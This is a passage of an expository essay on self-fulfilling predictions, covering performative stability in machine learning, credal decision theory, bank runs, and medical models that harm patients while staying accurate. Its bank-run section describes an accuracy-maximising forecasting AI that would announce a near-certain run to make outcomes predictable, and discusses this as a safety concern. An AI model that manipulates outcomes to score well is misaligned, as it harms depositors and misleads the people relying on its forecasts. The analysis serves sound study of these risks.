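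The evidential theory gives the same answer under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues. The answer could differ if, for example, a bank used its more cautious models mainly in recessions. Deploying a cautious model would then be evidence of a recession, and defaults caused by the recession would count against the model under the evidential theory. Perdomo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the same model always produces the same distribution of data.

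Greaves's treatment of a self-fulfilling belief supports this reading. Carr reports that Greaves discusses a case in which someone's confidence in succeeding raises their chance of success, and that Greaves finds that the causal and evidential theories both allow only credences of 0 and 1. If the chance equals the credence, so that f(p) = p, every credence is a fixed point. The expected loss is p(1 − p), which is zero only at 0 and 1. The causal theory therefore allows only the optimal credences in this case and rules out the other stable ones.

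A forecaster can also reach a Nash equilibrium without applying any of these decision theories. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI that tries only to make its prediction match its model of the world, while the model updates on the prediction. This process can stop only at a fixed point. The AI doesn't choose among predictions by how accurate each would be if made, so it doesn't have to determine whether its influence is causal.

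### Is states-fixed accuracy an expectation of anything?

States-fixed evaluation gives each credence a number that philosophers usually call its expected accuracy. Carr argues that this number is not the expected accuracy of anyone's beliefs. In Carr's main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt could stop you from doing a handstand. Your chance of doing the handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Given this information, your credence is 0.5.

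You know that if you became certain of success, you would succeed and your loss would be zero. If you know a quantity's value for certain, your expected value for it should be that value. Yet states-fixed evaluation gives certainty of success an expected loss of 0.5, because you currently think you have an even chance of failing. It includes the possibility that you are certain of success and fall over, which the teacher has ruled out. A credence of 0.5 gets an expected loss of 0.25, so it ranks above certainty, which you know would be perfectly accurate.

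Carr attributes the problem to possible worlds in which you don't hold the credence being evaluated. In a world where you have credence 0.5 and fail, you can measure how far the number 1 is from the truth, but you have no credence of 1 whose accuracy this distance could describe. Carr concludes that states-fixed rules evaluate credence functions as mathematical objects, not as states of mind. Dominance arguments have the same problem. If each credence counts only in worlds where you hold it, certainty is more accurate than a credence of 0.5 in every possible case.

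The difficulty also arises without any causal influence, because people have credences about their own credences. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will have some particular credence in the handstand tomorrow. If you have it tomorrow, certainty that you have it will be perfectly accurate. But by today's states-fixed calculation, certainty has an expected loss of 0.5, while a credence of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. States-fixed rules can even allow someone to be certain of a proposition and also certain that she doesn't believe it. This is the credal version of Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is".

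Carr still doesn't adopt consequentialism, because a consequentialist has to be certain either that the handstand will succeed or that it will fail, although the teacher's information favours neither. Carr instead keeps the states-fixed rules but denies that the aim of having accurate beliefs can justify them, so they need some other justification.

In machine learning, the number that puzzles Carr can be interpreted as a decoupled risk, DPR(θ, θ′), which is the loss of one model on data that another has produced. The equivalent for beliefs is the expected loss of a bystander, whose credence does not affect the outcome. Suppose the student has a credence of 0.6 that he will fail, and a classmate has a credence of 0.4. The student's chance of failing is 0.4, so the classmate's expected loss is 0.24 and the student's is 0.28. In the handstand case, if your credence stayed at 0.5, a bystander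 who was certain you would succeed would have an expected loss of 0.5, the same figure that states-fixed evaluation gives for certainty.

A stable credence is then one that no bystander with the same information could improve on. This gives the states-fixed number a meaning but only partly answers Carr. The student can't adopt the classmate's credence and keep the classmate's expected loss, because if he moved to 0.4, his chance of failing would fall to 0.3 and his expected loss to 0.22. He would still need a reason to care about the bystander's accuracy instead of the accuracy he could have.

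Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, object to the feature that makes states-fixed evaluation so permissive. They distinguish two principles. Immodesty forbids a person to have credences that rate other credences as more accurate. Propriety requires that an acceptable measure of accuracy never make coherent credences violate Immodesty. The usual argument for Immodesty, from Lewis, is that if you trust a method that rates another method as more accurate, you should switch to the other one. Blackwell and Drucker point out that a person can satisfy Immodesty by changing her credences, so it doesn't follow that all coherent credences must satisfy it.

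Joyce argued for Propriety by claiming that any coherent credences could be the right ones to have, since you might learn that they match the chances. Blackwell and Drucker reply with the example of someone who is certain that an event has a chance of 1 and also certain that it won't happen. Her credences are coherent, but nothing she could learn about chances would make them reasonable. The student with a credence of 0.6 is in a milder version of this position if he knows that his chance of failing is 0.4.

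Blackwell and Drucker also consider someone who responds wrongly to her evidence and later finds out. It seems reasonable for her to switch to the credences she should have had. But under a strictly proper measure, she expects her present credences to be the most accurate, so switching looks like a mistake. They argue that ordinary updating on the discovery of her error would produce the switch only if she already had suitable conditional credences for such an error, and she may never have considered the possibility.

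Blackwell and Drucker's broader complaint is that we should be able to use a decision theory to criticise people. Nobody would accept a theory of practical choice whose utility functions guaranteed that whatever a person intended was best by her own standards, because people do intend the worse option out of laziness or weakness of will. They think epistemic decision theory should likewise allow for coherent people who fail to minimise expected inaccuracy.

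These examples make a good case that coherent credences can be unreasonable, but it is less clear that the problem lies in the measure of accuracy. A measure that isn't proper can reward the wrong forecast even for events people can't influence, as absolute distance did by rewarding a forecast of 0 for a risk of 0.3. Requiring credences to match known chances rules out the credences of the student, and of the person who is certain of both the chance and its opposite, without changing the measure of accuracy.

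### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank can choose its loss function for its own purposes, for example to reflect what it loses on a default. Once it has chosen, a forecast that lowers the loss by making customers more predictable serves those purposes, and there is no separate question of whether the evidence supports the forecast. A believer's accuracy score, however, matters only as far as it captures what makes a belief good, and Carr's handstand example suggests that a credence can get the best possible score without the evidence supporting it.

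The choice of loss also affects which credences are stable. Suppose the student's loss were the absolute distance from the outcome. A credence of 0 would produce a 0.1 chance of failing, and at that chance it would still have the lowest expected loss, so it would be stable but not honest. The match between stable predictors and honest credences therefore depends on a strictly proper loss, which epistemic utility theorists usually assume and machine learning researchers often don't.

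Setting a parameter also differs from holding a belief. A bank can program its model to forecast 0 while its staff know that the risk is 0.1. But if the student has a credence of 0 and understands his situation, he knows that his chance of failing is 0.1, and by the Principal Principle he should change his credence. He might therefore be able to keep the optimal credence only by not thinking about it. His problem involves only one proposition, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues note that Greaves's examples of people who knowingly adopt incorrect beliefs involve several, as when one false belief makes ten others accurate.

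A designer also sets a parameter deliberately, while people may not be able to choose their beliefs. Carr replies on behalf of epistemic utility theory that its talk of "acts" need not imply that belief is voluntary, because an observer can use the theory to evaluate someone else's credences. On this view, a theory could rank 0 as the student's best credence even if he has no way to adopt it.

Finally, a designer and a believer typically know different things. The bank can find out how customers respond by deploying one model after another. Carr's believer hears the response function from an infallible teacher. The student sits his examination once, with one credence, and can't find out how he would have done with another. To reach the stable credence by anything like retraining, he has to do it in his head before the examination, using what he already knows about how worry affects him.

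## A bank run: choosing among forecasts that would each come true

The loan, the coin and the student's examination each have one fixed point, so a forecaster who wants to be honest has only one number to report. A bank run can have several. If depositors expect a bank to survive, they leave their money in and it survives. If they expect it to fail, they rush to withdraw, and it fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

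Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a particular bank. Readers use this number when they decide whether to take their money out. After a forecast of p, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product of the three brackets is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these forecasts are fixed points. A forecast between 0.1 and 0.6 makes a run less likely than the AI said, and a forecast between 0.6 and 0.9 makes it more likely. For example, the probability of a run is 0.476 if the AI announces 0.5, and 0.718 if it announces 0.7.

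### Which forecast scores best

Each forecast p equals the probability of failure that it would produce, so its expected Brier loss is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1, 0.24 for 0.6 and 0.09 for 0.9. The forecast of 0.6 has the highest expected loss because it leaves the outcome most uncertain. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie, although the bank would probably survive under the first and fail under the second.

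Oesterheld and colleagues prove that intermediate fixed points score poorly under every strictly proper scoring rule. The expected score for honest reporting is a strictly convex function of the probability, so its value at any point between two others is lower than the corresponding weighted average of its values at those two, and at least one of the two scores better than the point between them. For a binary event, the best-scoring honest forecast is therefore always the lowest or highest fixed point.

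The scoring rule determines which forecast, if either, has the lower expected loss. The Brier loss gives forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 the same expected loss only because it treats a run and the absence of a run symmetrically. Suppose the newspaper added 0.1 to its AI's loss whenever a run occurred. The rule would still be strictly proper, because the addition doesn't depend on the forecast, but the expected loss would be 0.10 for a forecast of 0.1 and 0.18 for a forecast of 0.9.

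An AI that minimises its expected loss will not necessarily choose an honest forecast, and under the plain Brier loss it can expect a lower loss from a dishonest one.

| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 (fixed point) | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 (fixed point) | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 (fixed point) | 0.900 | 0.090 |
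| 1 (optimal) | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The performatively optimal forecast is that a run is certain. It raises the probability of a run to 0.946, so it is wrong by about five percentage points. The honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well, but exaggerating the higher one improves the score more. Moving from 0.9 to 1 makes a run 4.6 points more likely, whereas moving from 0.1 to 0 makes it only 1.9 points less likely. The product in the formula is smaller at 1 than at 0 because 1 is closer to the middle fixed point, so the resulting probability stays closer to the forecast.

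So a newspaper that selected its AI purely for accuracy would get a nearly certain bank run, even though it could have published an equally honest forecast of 0.9, or one of 0.1, which would have left the bank with a nine in ten chance of survival. The extra penalty for runs would prevent this, since any penalty above about 0.03 makes a calm forecast the best one. But the AI then has an incentive to prevent runs and still doesn't report honestly. With a penalty of 0.1, it would announce about 0.03 when the true probability was 0.08. The newspaper would also have to decide beforehand which outcome it wanted, which a forecaster's employer does not usually expect to do.

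### Which forecast retraining reaches

Suppose instead that the newspaper repeatedly retrains its AI, each time replacing the forecast with the frequency of runs that the last one produced. Starting from 0.5, the forecasts fall to 0.476, 0.446, 0.410 and 0.367, and reach 0.116 after ten rounds. Starting from 0.7, they rise to 0.718, 0.738, 0.759 and 0.781, and reach 0.880 after ten rounds. The forecasts converge to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it. Two newspapers that began with forecasts of 0.59 and 0.61 would therefore end up with forecasts near 0.1 and 0.9.

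The slope of f explains why. Close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining error by the slope there. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so errors shrink, but it is 1.225 at 0.6, so errors grow. A forecast of exactly 0.6 is performatively stable, yet retraining moves away from it after any small disturbance. For the Brier loss, the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires a sensitivity below 1, so it doesn't apply to this function. If the slope stayed below 1 everywhere, there would be only one fixed point, and retraining would converge to it.

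The newspaper's records will match whichever forecast it settles on. If it started its AI during a crisis, it will forecast 0.9 and see runs nine times out of ten. It can't tell from those records that the same depositors would have kept their money in the bank after a forecast of 0.1.

Oesterheld and colleagues think a predictor that reaches a fixed point by retraining could be safer than one that optimises its forecasts for their effects. The retrained predictor is honest, and it does not select among fixed points to make the world more predictable. But they don't treat honesty as all that matters. Ideally, they say, an AI would not think about how to influence the world at all. Alternatively, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. They also suggest that people could use an honest predictor only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. The bank run fails this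 test because it has more than one fixed point. A panic harms depositors just as much if the predictor arrived at that forecast by accident, and anyone who can set the first forecast can choose the outcome.

### When every credence is a fixed point

Greaves (2013) discusses an extreme case of self-fulfilling belief, called Leap. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of getting across equals his credence that he will. Every credence is therefore a fixed point, so retraining would leave his credence unchanged.

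As before, the causal and evidential theories allow him only certainty of success or certainty of failure. Neither theory favors one over the other, although he dies if he is certain of failure. The table compares these results with those for the newspaper's AI, treating the AI's published forecast as its credence.

| Evaluation | Bank run | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist, evidential or causal | 1 | 0 or 1 |
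| States-fixed | Any coherent credence | Any coherent credence |
| States-fixed, with credence equal to chance | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | Any credence |

Requiring credence to match chance allows only one credence for the student, 0.2. It allows three in the bank run and every credence in Leap.

The consequentialist answer to Leap isn't obviously wrong. Bob's only evidence about his jump is that his chance will match his credence, so he doesn't seem to be abandoning any particular credence. In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen therefore looks for self-fulfilling cases in which the evidence does favour a particular credence, and argues that consequentialist evaluation gives the wrong answer in them. Marxen calls this kind of evaluation conditional epistemic utility theory, because it scores each credence on the condition that the person adopts it.

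### Self-fulfilling pessimism

In the main example, Sony has to take a course in mathematical proofs, which will go well only if he does some unpleasant preparation. When he is highly confident that something will go badly, he can't make himself prepare for it, and his history suggests an even chance that he will avoid this pessimism. Marxen assumes that he should have a credence of 0.5 in doing badly, which has a Brier loss of 0.25 whether he does well or badly. If Sony became certain that he would do badly, he would almost surely skip the preparation and be right, so his loss would be close to zero. Consequentialist evaluation therefore rules out the credence of 0.5.

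It is debatable whether 0.5 is the right credence for Sony. He will do the work unless he becomes very pessimistic, so if he stayed at 0.5 he would probably do well, and 0.5 would be too high. A credence of 0.5 makes sense only as an estimate he makes before he knows whether he will become that pessimistic.

Marxen's next example largely avoids this difficulty. Friedrich knows from his records that about 40% of his working days are terrible, because of the workload, the commute or his boss. If he is certain that a day will be terrible, the thought depresses him and makes the day terrible. Being certain of a good day doesn't help much. If we ignore the few days in his records when he was already certain, his situation is like a bank run with a calm fixed point at 0.4 and a panicky one at 1. The loss is 0.24 at the first and zero at the second, so by consequentialist evaluation he does best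 if he is certain every day that the day will be terrible.

The damage also extends to related propositions. If Sony becomes certain that he will do badly, his grades will very likely suffer and his parents will very likely be frustrated. Consequentialist evaluation then recommends high credences in all of these propositions, although his evidence supported middling ones.

Pessimism here seems irrational for reasons other than its practical harm. Marxen supports this with a case in which the belief does almost no harm. A loud noise is unlikely, but if you were certain that one was coming, you would shout across the room to warn your partner, and your shout would be the loud noise. Being certain still looks like a mistake about the evidence.

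Defenders of epistemic utility theory have replied to a different problem, in which one false belief makes several others accurate, and Marxen asks whether any of their replies helps here. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein return to states-fixed evaluation. They argue that in practical reasoning we fit the world to our desires, whereas in epistemic reasoning we fit our beliefs to the world, so a credence's effect on the facts shouldn't count in its favour. On their view, a credence is valuable because it is accurate, not because it caused its own accuracy. Marxen compares this to a car trader who values cars only for their market price. She has no reason to care how a car came by its price, but if a new car will lose value as soon as she buys it, she should take that into account. Konek and Levinstein also say that epistemic norms are binding because they are good means to accuracy, and Marxen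 thinks that norms with that purpose can't ignore the effects of adopting a credence.

Richard Pettigrew accepts the consequentialist verdicts and explains away our resistance to them. He argues that we judge credences by whether they fit the evidence, a rule of thumb that is much easier than calculating expected accuracy and goes wrong only in bizarre cases. Marxen replies that self-fulfilling cases are part of everyday life. For example, a basketball player who is sure she will miss adjusts her technique and misses, and a recovering alcoholic who was certain of relapsing by the end of the week would start drinking now.

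In one of the weaker everyday cases, Ross is choosing where he and Rachel will eat. If he became sure that they were going to Bob's Burgers, he would order at once. But because the choice is his, becoming sure that they will go is hard to distinguish from deciding to go. The cases of Friedrich and the basketball player don't have this problem, since neither decides to have a terrible day or to miss.

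James Joyce proposes that a more accurate rival counts against a credence only if the rival is ratifiable, meaning that it would still look most accurate to someone who had adopted it. This disqualifies some manipulative forecasts as rivals. In the bank run, an AI that announced 1 would know that the probability was 0.946, so its announcement would not be ratifiable and could not count against an honest forecast of 0.1. The proposal still rules out 0.6, because 0.1 and 0.9 are both ratifiable and more accurate. But it doesn't help Friedrich, because once he is certain of a terrible day, he has every reason to remain certain. His certainty is therefore ratifiable and still counts against a credence of 0.4.

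Marxen notes that aiming for fit with the evidence instead of accuracy makes no difference either, because the extreme credence would fit the evidence perfectly once the person adopted it. Marxen concludes that the mistake is to treat rational belief as a means to any such goal.

In these cases, the evidence depends on the past much as retraining does. Friedrich's records support a credence of 0.4 because he was seldom certain of a terrible day when he made them. If he had woken up certain every morning, they would show one terrible day after another and support a credence of 1. Following the evidence keeps him at the fixed point where he already is. That may be all a reasonable belief requires, but it doesn't make that fixed point the better one.

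### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, a forecast can confirm itself by influencing who gets treated. Doctors use outcome prediction models to estimate, for example, a patient's chance of surviving six months. They may then reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with good prospects. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) ask when such a model can harm patients and still appear accurate after a hospital starts using it.

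Their example is a hypothetical medical centre that has given palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to give less because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But only fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats only patients who don't benefit.

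Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 0.6 chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The others have a 0.4 chance with it and a 0.2 chance without it. The usual test of such a model is discrimination, or how well it separates patients who survive from those who don't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure discrimination by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 before deployment to 0.71 afterwards, because withholding radiotherapy from the second group widens the gap between the two groups' survival chances. The average Brier loss also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22, even though the model still predicts 0.4 for patients who now have a 0.2 chance.

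van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the old policy. Their results concern a simple setting. The model uses one feature with two values, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the model leads them to treat one group and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither outcome is certain in either group.

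In this setting, a model is self-fulfilling whenever treatment makes the predicted outcome at least as likely in both groups. If the predicted outcome is survival, any treatment that never reduces survival meets this condition. The model is harmful exactly when it takes treatment away from a group that benefited from it or gives treatment to a group that the treatment hurts. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so a good validation result does not show that using the model will help.

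A change in AUC can still be informative to someone who knows what doctors did before and whom they treat now:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Previous policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good predicted outcomes | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good predicted outcomes | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with bad predicted outcomes | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
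| Patients with bad predicted outcomes | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |

The third row covers a model that identifies people at high risk of a heart attack so that doctors can give them a drug. If the drug works, it brings their risk closer to everyone else's and makes heart attacks harder to predict. The AUC then falls because the model is helping, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy might withdraw the model.

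Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only under unusual conditions. They calculated outcomes for a range of treatment effects and group differences, focusing mainly on treatments that help on average. They found such models at ordinary effect sizes, including cases where the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. For some of these models, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

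Calibration is a stricter test than discrimination. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 0.4 chance of survival, 40% survive. The centre's model was calibrated on past data but isn't after deployment, since only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, doctors either treat each group as before or have changed treatment only where the change doesn't affect survival. A loss of calibration therefore shows that the model has affected patients, but not whether it has helped them.

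If the centre retrained its model on the new data, even this warning would disappear. The model would predict a 0.2 chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, doctors would go on withholding radiotherapy, and 20% of those patients would survive. The new model's forecasts would be calibrated and honest, and the model would be performatively stable.

The centre would face the same choice as the newspaper if it instead treated every patient whose predicted survival was above 0.3. A patient with a fast-growing tumour would then have a 0.4 chance of survival after a forecast of 0.4, because she would get the therapy, and a 0.2 chance after a forecast of 0.2, because she wouldn't. Both forecasts are fixed points. A centre that had always treated such patients would arrive at 0.4, and one that had never treated them would arrive at 0.2. The Brier loss is 0.24 for the forecast of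 0.4 and 0.16 for the forecast of 0.2, and no other forecast has a loss below 0.16. The forecast of 0.2 is therefore both honest and performatively optimal, even though it halves her chance of survival by leaving her untreated.

The evidence for this kind of harm is theoretical. van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, and they leave features with more than two values and more varied treatment histories to later work. They point to prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer that doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects, which is the sort of policy their example describes. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI centres on predictive performance. In their view, the best test is a trial that randomly gives only some caregivers access to the model and compares outcomes for the two groups' patients.

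## A forecast that makes itself false

In the bank run, a higher forecast made the event more likely, so more than one forecast could come true. A higher forecast can also make the event less likely. Greaves describes such a case, called Promotion, in the same paper as Bob's leap. Alice is up for promotion, but her boss is insecure and prefers people who lack confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so her chance of promotion is one minus her credence that she will get it.

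The response function is f(p) = 1 − p, and its only fixed point is 0.5. If Alice has credence p, her expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (2p − 1)² = 1 − 3p + 3p²

This is lowest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, so her stable credence is also her optimal one. In the coin example, the forecaster gained by exaggerating because the coin's chance moved in the same direction as her forecast, but Alice's chance moves in the opposite direction. If she raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.6, her chance falls to 0.4. The first term falls from 0.25 to 0.24 because the outcome is a little easier to predict, but the second rises from 0 to 0.04 because her credence is now 0.2 above the chance.

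The two credences are equal only because the case is symmetrical. If the boss gave Alice a chance of 1 − 0.8p, her stable credence would be 0.556 and her optimal one 0.538.

Retraining doesn't find the fixed point. Suppose Alice starts with a credence of 0.3 and keeps moving to whatever chance her last credence gave her. A credence of 0.3 gives her a 0.7 chance, so she moves to 0.7, which gives her a 0.3 chance, so she moves back. Each move would lower her expected loss if the chance stayed the same. At a 0.7 chance, her expected loss is 0.37 with a credence of 0.3 and 0.21 with a credence of 0.7. But moving to 0.7 changes the chance to 0.3, which brings her expected loss back to 0.37. The slope of f is −1, so her distance from 0.5 never shrinks. The convergence theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a sensitivity below 1.

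Smaller steps solve the problem. With the Brier loss, a gradient step moves the forecast part of the way towards the frequency that the last forecast produced. If Alice moves a fifth of the way each time, she goes from 0.3 to 0.38, 0.428 and 0.457, and approaches 0.5. If she moves halfway, she gets there at once. Her forecasts converge for any step short of the full distance. If the frequency responds more steeply to the forecast, she needs smaller steps, because each change in the forecast moves the frequency further in the opposite direction.

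### When no forecast can come true

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which small steps don't help either. An event happens if the forecast is below one half and doesn't happen otherwise. Every forecast is wrong, so no stable predictor exists. A forecaster who starts at 0 and keeps retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

There is still an optimal forecast. Below one half, the event happens and the loss is (1 − p)², which is always more than 0.25. From one half upwards, it doesn't happen and the loss is p², which is lowest at one half. The optimal forecast is therefore 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. Alice's best credence and its expected loss were the same, but for a different reason:

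| After a forecast of 0.5 | Promotion | Event with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss due to randomness | 0.25 | 0 |
| Loss due to error | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lowest expected loss for a bystander | 0.25 | 0 |

Nobody could predict Alice's promotion better than she does, but anyone who hears the forecast of 0.5 for the other event knows that the event won't happen.

Alice's response function is continuous, but the one with the cut-off jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5. As in Simon's argument, a continuous curve has to meet the diagonal, where f(p) = p, whereas a curve that jumps can cross the diagonal without meeting it. The function with the cut-off crosses at p = 0.5, where it would have to equal 0.5 to meet the diagonal, but it never takes that value.

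Brouwer's theorem, which covers forecasts of several quantities, states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. A forecast for a race between three candidates is a list of three probabilities that sum to 1, and all such lists together form a triangle. The response function maps each forecast to the probabilities it produces, which are also a point in the triangle. If the function is continuous, at least one forecast matches the probabilities it produces.

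Even when a fixed point exists, retraining can fail to reach it. Suppose the event's probability falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The fixed point is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.49 and retrains moves to 0.6, then to 0, then to 1, and keeps alternating between 0 and 1.

Logicians use the same kind of slope to keep reasoners consistent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to claims, including claims about its own future probabilities. Its theorem on self-trust uses a quantity that rises from 0 to 1 over a short interval, rather than a yes-or-no test of whether a future probability is above some number, so the reasoner sees its future beliefs only with limited precision. According to the paper, the theorem would be false with a sharp cut-off.

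Perdomo notes that school counsellors often act on a sharp cut-off, giving extra attention to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a fixed number. Suppose that a student has a 0.8 chance of graduating with help and a 0.4 chance without it, and that counsellors help anyone with a forecast below 0.6 (the numbers are invented). If the forecast is below 0.6, the student gets help and the chance is 0.8. If it is 0.6 or higher, the student gets no help and the chance is 0.4. So no forecast is accurate, and a school that retrained its model every year would help such students one year and not the next. The school has no fixed point because it helps students with bad forecasts, whereas the medical centre had two because it treated patients with good ones.

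It has no optimal forecast either. A forecast of 0.59 gets the student help and has an expected loss of 0.204. The loss keeps falling slightly as the forecast approaches 0.6, but at 0.6 the help stops and the loss jumps to 0.28. An optimal predictor may therefore not exist when the response can jump, although Perdomo and colleagues say that optimal predictors, unlike stable ones, always exist. This matters little in practice, because a school that reports whole percentages would choose 0.59, even though that forecast is 21 points too low.

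### A sentence about one's own credence

Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) uses a jump of this kind to argue against the requirement that credences be coherent. An example is the sentence S, "It is not the case that my credence in S is at least 0.5." S is true if the believer's credence in it is below 0.5 and false otherwise. The response function is the same as for the event with the cut-off, but here the credence determines whether S is true by logic rather than through anyone's behaviour.

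Suppose a believer has one credence in S and another in its negation, and her total loss is the sum of the two Brier losses. If she is coherent, the credences sum to 1.

| Credence in S | Credence in not-S | S is | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | True | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | True | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | False | 2 |

The best coherent credences are 0.5 in S and 0.5 in not-S, with a loss of 0.5. A believer can halve that loss by keeping her credence in S at 0.5 and becoming certain of not-S. Only her credence in S affects whether S is true, so she can set her credence in not-S to match the truth without changing it. Coherence rules this out because it requires the two credences to sum to 1. Under consequentialist evaluation, the best credences are therefore 0.5 in S and 1 in not-S, which are incoherent.

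Joyce's theorem that some alternative dominates any incoherent set of credences still holds here. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 have a lower total loss than 0.5 and 1 whether S is true (1.125 against 1.25) or false (0.125 against 0.25). But the believer can't achieve the loss of 0.125, because lowering her credence in S to 0.25 makes S true, which gives her a loss of 1.125. The dominance argument compares the pairs with the truth of S held fixed, but moving from one pair to the other changes whether S is true.

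Campbell-Moore (2016) points out in *Self-Referential Probability* that, even without considering accuracy, sentences like S can make coherence inconsistent with introspection, the principle that a person is certain of what her own credences are. If a believer has a credence of 0.5 in S and knows it, she can be certain that S is false, so coherence requires a credence of 0. But if she has a credence of 0 and knows it, she can be certain that S is true. A coherent believer can therefore keep a credence of 0.5 in S only if she isn't certain that she has it.

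Caie used a similar sentence against Bas van Fraassen's theory of rationality, under which a person's credences are rational only if they could be calibrated over some larger set of propositions. As Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, if Annie's credence in the sentence is below 0.5, then it and every relevantly similar sentence are true, and if her credence is 0.5 or more, they are all false. The proportion of true sentences can't match her credence in either case, so the theory makes her irrational whatever her credence is.

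*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* argues against dismissing these cases as a trick of self-reference. Campbell-Moore shows that an ordinary situation can have the same structure. She changes Promotion so that the boss promotes Alice exactly if Alice's credence that she will be promoted is below one half. "I will be promoted" then behaves like S, although it doesn't mention credences. Campbell-Moore also argues that a formal language that can't express sentences like S can't properly handle quantification or many ordinary statements about probability.

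A machine predictor usually can't follow Caie's recommendation, because its design forces its probabilities to be coherent. A typical classifier rescales its outputs so that they sum to 1, or reports a single number p and leaves users to infer 1 − p. If it gives S a probability of 0.5, it gives not-S 0.5 as well, and its total loss can't go below 0.5.

A machine with separate outputs for S and not-S could report 0.5 for S and 1 for not-S, but repeated retraining wouldn't lead it there. When the output for S is 0.5, S is false, so the retrained outputs are 0 and 1. These make S true, so the next outputs are 1 and 0. Each retrained pair is coherent, because exactly one of S and not-S is true. Only a machine that chose its outputs by the loss they would cause would arrive at Caie's incoherent pair.

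### Replies to Caie

Campbell-Moore agrees that a believer's credences affect whether S is true but rejects Caie's way of scoring them. She shows that it can require people to have negative credences, to be wrong about their own credences, and to have different credences in logically equivalent sentences. For example, "S or S" is equivalent to S, but its truth depends only on the believer's credence in S. The believer gets the lowest total loss with a credence of 0.5 in S and 0 in "S or S". The requirements also change with the measure of inaccuracy.

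Campbell-Moore suggests that the believer should instead use her current credences to judge possible ones. With a strictly proper measure, this is states-fixed evaluation, and it no longer favours incoherent credences over coherent ones. But, as with the student's examination, it is too permissive, because it allows a credence of 0.9 in S even though anyone who knows that the believer has that credence can work out that S is false.

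Campbell-Moore also considers the well-known betting argument for coherence. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Incoherent credences leave her open to one, but a bookmaker who knows her credences can use S to win against her even if they are coherent. If her credence in S is at least 0.5, he sells her a bet on S at the price she thinks fair, and the bet pays nothing. If her credence is lower, he buys the bet from her and collects the payout. Campbell-Moore concludes that a person in this position shouldn't bet according to her credences.

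Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgment about a closely related sentence, which Bowen calls the Probabilistic Liar. If suspending judgment about S means having no credence in it at all, then S is true, because S is true whenever the believer does not have a credence of at least 0.5 in it. Someone who noticed this would have a reason to stop suspending judgment. Campbell-Moore discusses a less drastic possibility, in which a set of probability functions, rather than a single one, represents a person's beliefs. She shows that this makes it easier to give a consistent account of sentences like S.

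In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie later raised the more general objection that consequentialism about credences usually gives no useful answer in ordinary cases. Caie doesn't take a demand for incoherence to refute the theory by itself, since consequentialist theories in ethics also have surprising implications, and a simple theory that gets most ordinary cases right might be correct about the strange ones.

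To calculate the expected accuracy of adopting a credence of 0.7 in rain, a person needs a view about whether it would rain if she adopted that credence. Normally her credence would make no difference, but there are odd possible worlds in which adopting it would stop the rain. If she has credences only about whether it will rain, and none about how rain depends on her beliefs, then the expected accuracy is undefined for 0.7 and for nearly every other credence she could adopt. Caie argues that the theory must then count all her options as permissible, count them all as impermissible, or be unable to assess any of them.

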